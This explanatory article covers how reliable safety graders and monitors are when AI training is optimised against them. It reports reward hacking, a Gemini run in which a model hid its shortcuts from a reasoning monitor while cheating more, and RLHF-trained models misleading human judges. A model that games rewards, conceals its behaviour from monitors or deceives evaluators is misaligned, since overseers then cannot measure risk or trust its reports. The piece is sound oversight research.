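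### When the true score starts to fall

The best-known experiment on this problem measured the quality of answers, not their safety. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

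They then optimised a language model's answers against each small reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The true score, starting from zero, followed these curves:

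best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. With best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the formula gives the starting score again. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per request, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

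Random error in the small reward model can't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed, so it must have another cause, such as errors that follow a pattern the training can exploit. If the model's score were the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, half of any gain in its score would be real on average. The true score would rise more slowly than the measured one but never fall. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed true scores, with noise that is either normal or bounded.

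Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not reach its peak true score sooner. Penalising the model for moving away from its original answers had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

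*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues in which the true score also rose and fell when the training used preferences directly, without a separate reward model. A better grader seems to help, but these experiments measure an average score, so they do not show how a safety grader's miss rate changes.

### A safety grader as the reward

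Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, measured how much of the remaining harm a safety grader missed as training went on. Their main grader was Jev, a commercial system that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Jev's verdict stands when its confidence is at least 93%, and less certain cases can go to a stronger grader. The most serious error is a harmful response that Jev passes with high confidence, because it never reaches the stronger grader.

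Before any training, Jev was compared with human labels on 1,609 responses, of which 267 were harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the harmful ones, or 11.2%, and never confidently flagged a safe one. Two other safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently passed 15 and 16 of the same 30. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have confidently passed only about three of them, so checking Jev with another classifier would catch fewer of its misses than the classifier's overall accuracy suggests. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% reduced the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but 63% of all responses would then have needed the stronger grader.

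The researchers tracked two measures on responses to harmful requests:

share of passed harm = harmful responses that the grader confidently passes ÷ all harmful responses

amount of passed harm = harmful responses that the grader confidently passes ÷ all responses

The share is a miss rate that counts only confident misses. The amount is the share multiplied by the true risk, so it can fall while the share rises. People could not label the 76,800 responses that each run produced, so the reference labels came from two other graders, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, which did not affect the reward.

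#### Results with a probability reward

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models. On harmful requests, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On other requests, the models earned a reward for not refusing and, in some runs, also for being helpful.

The amount of passed harm, as labeled by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs with this reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The share rose in nine. The amount as labeled by gpt-oss fell in ten. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299, using Qwen3Guard's labels. The last two rows come from runs with a yes-or-no reward.

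| Run | Harmful responses | Share of harm passed | Amount of harm passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Llama, probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 13% → 32% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Qwen, probability, run 1 | 13.6% → 4.5% | 12% → 26% | 1.62% → 1.19% |
| Llama, yes-or-no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Llama, yes-or-no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10% → 30% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

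A developer who corrected the later figure using the earlier share of passed harm would underestimate the risk. If the grader raised no false alarms and caught everything it did not confidently pass:

corrected risk ÷ true risk = (1 − new share) ÷ (1 − old share)

In the second Llama run with the probability reward, the corrected risk would be 22% too low. This error is small compared with the 71% fall in harmful responses, so the developer would still be right that the model had improved.

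#### Results with a yes-or-no reward

The yes-or-no reward used the same grader, but gave a response one point if Jev's probability of harm was below 50% and zero otherwise. In both Llama runs, the share of responses that were harmful but passed by Jev rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. In the second run, harmful responses that Jev did not confidently pass fell by half, from 17.5% to 8.7% of responses, while those it did confidently pass nearly doubled.

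A likely reason is that the probability reward still distinguishes between responses that pass. A harmful response rated 5% likely to be harmful scores slightly below a plain refusal rated 1%, and this difference pushes training somewhat toward the refusal. The yes-or-no reward gives both one point.

The yes-or-no reward also gave the model less to learn from. The training method compares eight responses to the same request, and if all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This happened for 92% of harmful requests with the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70–75% with the probability reward. But the form of the reward may not be the whole explanation. When GPT-4o mini supplied yes-or-no verdicts instead, the amount of passed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, though no change was significant. Lee, Moon and colleagues did not test Jev's yes-or-no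 reward on Qwen.

A standard benchmark, HarmBench, would not have revealed the problem, because the attack success rate on it fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% in both yes-or-no runs. The increase in passed harm was concentrated in answers to medical and mental-health requests, where it reached 5.2 and 6.7 points. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and gpt-oss's labels showed no significant change on those requests.

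#### Reference graders with the same weakness

The reference labels also come from graders, and if a reference grader misses the same harm as the reward grader, its labels can't show that this harm is growing. This may have happened in the two runs that used WildGuard instead of Jev as the source of the reward. The amount of passed harm stayed flat in both runs by Qwen3Guard's labels but rose in both by gpt-oss's labels. One of these increases was significant, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses.

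Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then gave the requested content anyway. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. In the run with the significant increase, gpt-oss's figures imply that harmful responses fell from about 10% to 3%, while the share of them that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 10% to 66%. A count that left out these confident misses would have shown harm falling by 88%, but the total fell by about 69%. Correcting that count for the original 10% miss rate would still have underestimated the remaining risk by 62%.

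No person checked those WildGuard responses, so the increase measured with gpt-oss may be too large. Two people did label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs trained with Jev's probability reward. Of 60 responses that Jev had passed with high confidence and Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe or controversial, only eight (13.3%) were harmful according to the final human labels. Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe rather than controversial, two were harmful. The reference grader therefore seems to overstate the number of harmful responses that Jev passed by a factor of seven to nine. If it overstated the increase under the yes-or-no reward by the same factor, the real increase would be about 0.2 points.

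The audit also found two harmful responses that neither grader had flagged, which implies a rate of about 0.1% of responses. By the same human labels, harmful responses that Jev passed but Qwen3Guard flagged also make up roughly 0.1%. Each estimate depends on two cases, but they suggest that Qwen3Guard may miss as much of the harm Jev passes as it finds.

That 0.1% is uncertain because the annotators saw only 15 refusals, though refusals made up 94.5% of the responses that both graders called safe. None of the 15 was harmful, but a sample that small can't rule out a harm rate of several percent among refusals. Outright refusals are rarely harmful, though the WildGuard runs show that a response can begin as a refusal and still cause harm.

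Stronger graders would not have solved the problem. Ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed were harmful by the final human label. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught the same one. The annotators agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.21, and did not both call any of these responses harmful. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator, so the figures partly reflect that person's standard. Counting a response as harmful if either annotator said so would raise the rate from 13.3% to 33.3%.

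The sample came only from the end of training, so it can't show whether passed harm rose or fell by human judgement. The claim that it fell depends on the two reference graders.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

A training run at Google shows a larger effect on a different surrogate. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as code written only to pass a test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by accident. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

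Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The share of shortcuts that the model doesn't mention is the miss rate of a monitor that reads only the reasoning. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, it would take 126 at the end and mention 80. The count of mentioned shortcuts would fall by about 10%, and the count of suspicious words would fall by 61%, although the model was cheating more.

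The penalty seems to be why the model stopped mentioning its cheating, since mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible. Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The company cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

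### When training misleads the people who check

People can usually correct a grader's errors, but training a model may also make their judgements of its answers less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects what people approve of. People judged whether the answers the model gave before and after this training were correct.

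| Task and reward | People's error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people judged its answers less accurately than a coin toss would. The training had made the answers more convincing without making the model better at the task, and people accepted many more of the wrong ones. If a wrong answer counts as the harmful output, their miss rate rose.

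When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead of for seeming correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so training itself was not the cause. They conclude that the models rewarded for seeming correct had exploited human weaknesses because that reward was imperfect.

The tasks were hard to judge even before training, and instructions for making a weapon may be easier to recognise than a subtle error in a program. Still, a double-labelled sample collected after training could contain more human mistakes than one collected before. This could explain the weak agreement in the Jev audit, but the cases may also have always been borderline. To tell these explanations apart, the same annotators would have to label comparable responses from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

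### Safer models and less reliable graders

There is fairly strong evidence that training on a grader's verdicts can make a model safer. In the 11 runs with Jev's probability reward, the share of responses that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful fell by 61% to 91%. In the two main Llama runs with that reward, the attack success rate on HarmBench, measured by a classifier not used in training, fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one and 15.3% in the other. Adding a reward for helpfulness lowered the rates to 1.7% and 3.3%.

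Part of the improvement came with a loss of usefulness. Without the helpfulness reward, Llama's average answer to ordinary requests shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other, and another model usually rated the original answers higher. Qwen's refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless requests that look dangerous rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. The helpfulness reward solved the problem with ordinary answers on Llama but not on Qwen, and refusals remained high in some runs.

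Progress was also uneven, so the result depended on when the researchers stopped training. In one Llama run that used GPT-4o mini's verdicts as the reward, attack success was 73.0% after 100 steps, 1.7% after 200 and 7.7% after 300.

The evidence that training makes the grader a worse measure of risk is less precise, because it depends heavily on reference graders. But the results agree across two reward graders, two models and Google's run. With Jev's probability reward, a developer could use the grader to tell that the model had become safer, but not how much risk remained, because the grader understated it. In Google's run, a developer could not even use the grader to tell whether risk had risen or fallen, plausibly because the penalty applied to the model's account of its behaviour, which the model could change without giving up the shortcut.

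Lee, Moon and colleagues recommend using two reference graders that play no part in the reward to track the share and the amount of harm that gets passed, and having people check what remains. Those checks need labels for the trained model's outputs that the grader passed. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, ruling out a rate of harm above 0.1% would take about 3,000 randomly chosen outputs with no harm found, while the Jev audit covered 158 confidently passed responses.

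## Observations of systems in use

There is less published evidence about graders in everyday use than about graders in experiments. Companies sometimes study their own products or publish failure rates from real traffic, but they rarely give enough information to calculate the true risk.

### A gate that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and is supposed to place the order only after the customer confirms it. A language-model grader gives each conversation a pass or fail for understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising its replies. The grader can also write notes about suspected bugs. A separate gate gives the verdict that can block a release.

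People read the full conversations and recorded a problem pattern only if it recurred. In one batch they confirmed nine patterns, and the automated system had caught two of them. With so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate flagged none.

The paper is probably wrong to credit the gate with catching the two patterns. By the paper's numbering, the first batch covers conversations 166 to 196 and the second covers 166 to 265. If the gate flagged none of the 100 conversations in the second batch, it can't have caught two patterns among the first 31. The two catches probably came from a log of low scores that the grader also produces.

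The gate could hardly have caught such defects, because it does not use the grader's scores and fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns no reply or breaks a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote bug notes on 125 and the gate failed none. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

A second problem was that the grader had no category for most of the faults described in the notes. Of the 125 notes, 114 described a fault in the confirmation step or the cart, and the grader filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then tells the agent to confirm anyway. Judging the agent's reply requires comparing the allergy with the items in the cart, but the grader filed this case under brand voice too. Across all batches, people confirmed 30 patterns,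 and half of them were in areas that the grader's three categories don't cover.

Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the grader often recorded the defects in notes that the system then discarded. It is less certain that the notes were accurate, because the researchers sorted them by keyword and did not compare them with human labels. In a separate check, two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the grader's output, and at least one found a defect in 16, or 20%. The grader wrote notes on 57% of conversations. If the two sets of conversations are similar, roughly two-thirds of the notes were false alarms, and a gate that acted on every note would have overstated the defect rate almost threefold. The annotators missed some defects, so the overstatement may be smaller.

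#### Why the correction fails at zero

The Rogan–Gladen correction is the measured risk minus the false-alarm rate, divided by J, so it can't give a result above zero when a gate flags nothing. A developer who assumed that the gate caught 20% of defects and raised no false alarms would calculate 0 ÷ 0.2 = 0, which would suggest that the product has no defects. But if the gate can't respond to these defects, J is zero and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

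Zhang, Wang and Lei argue that when a gate flags nothing, the result puts no limit on the true rate of defective conversations unless the developer has independent human data. A small amount of such data can be enough to set a limit. Suppose human labels show that a gate catches at least 20% of defective conversations. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, no flags in 100 conversations means the gate's long-run flag rate is probably below 3%, so the true rate is probably below 3% ÷ 0.2, or 15%. If the gate might catch only 2% of defective conversations, the same calculation gives a limit of 150%, which rules out nothing.

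Prediction-powered inference doesn't break down in this way. With no flags, it simply returns the share of harmful outputs in the human-labelled sample.

For gates that do flag something, the paper calculates that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. This range is illustrative because the researchers assumed the false-alarm rates and treated the share of patterns caught as the share of defective conversations caught.

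The percentages may also not apply to ordinary customers, because a test driver generated the conversations. It was weighted towards complicated requests, such as cancellations and dietary needs, which tend to produce the defects that the gate is worst at catching. The researchers work for the company that makes the agent, and a single analyst labelled the batch with 23 defects. The evidence that the gate was disconnected is stronger, because it comes from the program's code and logs. Other developers can check for the same fault by sending known failures through their whole system and confirming that the gate blocks them.

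### Developers' estimates from real traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a failure rate from representative conversations and the accuracy of the monitor that measured it. The monitor reads a model's written reasoning and flags responses that misrepresent what the model thought or did. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an older model, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset of deceptive and honest conversations, the monitor's precision was 81% and its recall was 84%.

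Multiplying each measured rate by precision and dividing by recall gives true rates of about 4.6% and 2.0%, close to the measured rates. This calculation works only if the monitor had the same precision on real traffic as on the dataset. Precision depends on how common deception is, and OpenAI doesn't report what share of the dataset was deceptive. If half was, the monitor's false-alarm rate on the dataset was about 20%. On gpt-5-thinking's traffic, it can't have been much above 2.1%, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of responses in total. The two false-alarm rates could match only if at most about 10% of the dataset was deceptive.

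A safer approach is to keep the 84% recall and try different false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate on traffic | True rate for o3 | True rate for gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

The true rate for gpt-5-thinking could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 2.5%. The improvement over o3 is more certain, at 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points in every row, if the monitor makes errors at the same rates on both models. OpenAI could narrow the range by having people label a few hundred randomly chosen flagged responses from the traffic to estimate the monitor's precision there. Checking its recall would also require labels for responses it did not flag.

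#### Rates without precision or recall

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts. Among users active in a given week, the estimates are 0.07% for psychosis or mania and 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures describe the users' condition, not the model's failures, but both are hard to measure because they are rare.

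The company explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. It gives neither precision nor recall, so we can't calculate the true rates. If recall were 80% and precision 20%, the true rate for psychosis or mania would be 0.0025% of messages. If recall were 50% and precision 90%, it would be 0.018%, about seven times as high.

The same post gives automated estimates that a model update reduced undesired responses in real traffic by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found reductions of 39% to 52%. The automated estimates compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, so the gap doesn't show that the automated estimates are wrong. Clinicians could test those estimates by labelling a sample of the same responses from real traffic. Some uncertainty would remain,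 because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

#### Predictions checked with the same grader

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, drawn from about 700,000 conversations. Graders based on GPT-5 supplied all the labels. Per 100,000 of the model's turns, they flagged 322 for fabricated facts, 63 for harassment and 4.6 for extremist content. OpenAI had validated the graders, but the paper doesn't give their precision or recall. The extremism figure corresponds to only about 32 flagged turns, so one person could read them all and set a lower bound on the true rate.

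To predict these rates before release, the researchers had the new model rewrite replies in an earlier model's conversations, the same approach behind OpenAI's harassment estimate for GPT-5.5. After release, they used the same graders on real replies. In three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

This tests the prediction method but provides little evidence about the graders' accuracy. Suppose 5 turns in 100,000 are truly harmful, and a grader catches them all but wrongly flags another 50. The predicted and observed rates would both be about 55 in 100,000, so the prediction would look accurate even though both rates were about eleven times the true one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates refer to the graders' output, which may be imperfect.

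*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calls such graded production rates "ground truth" and uses them to test predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their rates on WildChat and in real traffic. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, which they take as evidence that the results reflect more than the grader's quirks. But a grader that was harsher on one model's style would make that model rank worse in both, so grader bias could also account for some of the correlation.

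Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They also recomputed GPT-5's scores on an older test because the graders had changed since its release.

#### Recall for failures nobody expected

A monitor's recall may be much lower for new kinds of failure than for those in its test set. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested a monitor that rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. It caught nearly all of the 21 transcripts that staff labelled clearly severe, but its recall at level 3 was 69% on 63 borderline ones.

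OpenAI then simulated an unforeseen problem by removing the description of a category from the monitor's instructions and having the monitor rate examples of that category again. The monitor still gave 95% of the level 3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Because staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, they would probably not see most cases of a new kind. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to show reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

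In the same tests, the monitor rated 0.01% of GPT-5.5's outputs at level 3. We can't convert this into a true rate because we don't know the monitor's precision, and its recall depends heavily on the type of failure.

### An accurate label for the wrong target

A surrogate label can be recorded without error and still differ from the true label. A well-known example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the following year. Insurance claims record costs accurately, while health needs are harder to measure.

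The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared the scores with the patients' later costs and with measures of health such as the number of active chronic conditions. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

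The gap arose because the hospital spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer access to care was part of the reason. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but cost still understated need by more for Black patients, which is a differential error in the terms used for graders. The researchers calculated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

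In new models trained on the same data, changing only the label almost doubled the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores. The share was 14.1% when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tested a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, telling it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm was free of racial bias.

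### Random checks after release

Comparing the hospital algorithm's predictions with actual costs every month would never have revealed the problem. Monitoring has to use labels for the outcome that matters, and some of those labels must be for outputs that the grader passed. Suppose users in the running example find a way to disguise harmful requests, so that the true risk rises from 2% to 4% and the grader's miss rate rises from 20% to 60%.

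| Per 10,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Harmful and missed | 40 | 240 |
| Safe but flagged | 490 | 480 |
| Measured risk | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| True risk | 2% | 4% |

The measured risk falls slightly, and reviewers who see only flagged outputs find the same number of real failures as before. All the additional harm is among the outputs the grader passed. In random samples of 1,000 outputs from each period, reviewers would find about 20 harmful outputs before the change and 40 after. A standard power calculation gives about a 75% chance that a difference of that size would be statistically significant.

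Pinterest has used random samples in its daily monitoring for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues explain that every post with views that day has some chance of entering the sample, even if the company's safety models rate it harmless. Popular and suspicious posts have a higher chance, and the estimate gives them less weight to compensate. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high when sampling used both suspicion and popularity as when it used popularity alone. A language model labels the sample, and people label a random part of it. Less accurate suspicion scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. In a simulation with badly degraded scores, the confidence interval was 63% wider.

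Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the grader's false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the grader and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the system is designed to detect. The first condition means that roughly one flag in ten is false, so people could test it by labelling a few hundred flags instead of searching tens of thousands of safe posts for rare false alarms.

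#### Adding the grader's labels to the checks

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents an alarm rule that uses only true labels. Like the monitor in the GLIDE library, the rule limits the total chance of a false alarm no matter how often the developer checks. It also ignores changes in the inputs that don't increase the risk.

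Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a grader's labels to this method:

1. Before release, use labelled data to calculate an upper confidence limit for the normal risk.
2. At each step after release, collect a few true labels and many grader labels, and combine them with prediction-powered inference.
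3. Average the results since release and calculate a lower confidence limit for that average.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit for the normal risk by more than a chosen tolerance.

The estimate is unbiased, however poor the grader is, as long as the true labels come from a random sample of current outputs. In the example of disguised requests, the grader's average error would fall from 4.5 points to 2.4, and the corrected risk would rise from 2% to 4% on average.

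The researchers tested the method on a small language model that answered exam questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The method based on true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered one at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as a better grader and a weight tuned during monitoring, the average alarm came at about step 450. The default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance would delay the alarms. The grader would help less with serious harms, which are much rarer than wrong answers.

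Like GLIDE's monitor, this method averages over the whole period since release, which can hide a recent problem. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point, and the risk is 2% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 4%. The average would take another 1,000 steps to reach 3%, even if the developer knew the true risk at every step.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by estimating the risk only over a recent window. The system obtains true labels for a uniform random sample of outputs from the window and calculates an upper confidence limit for the current risk. If that limit is too high, the system stops answering on its own, hands cases to people and can return to an earlier model or start retraining. Warning signs that don't require labels, such as a change in the inputs or in the model's confidence, help decide how many labels to collect.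 They don't affect which outputs are sampled, because the confidence limit's guarantee depends on uniform sampling.

The system had almost no safety violations in tests on medical images, other pictures and artificial data, but the tests did not include language models. A short window requires new labels more often. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the risk in a single window is below 1% requires about 300 labels, none of which show harm, and a guarantee that covers repeated checks requires more.
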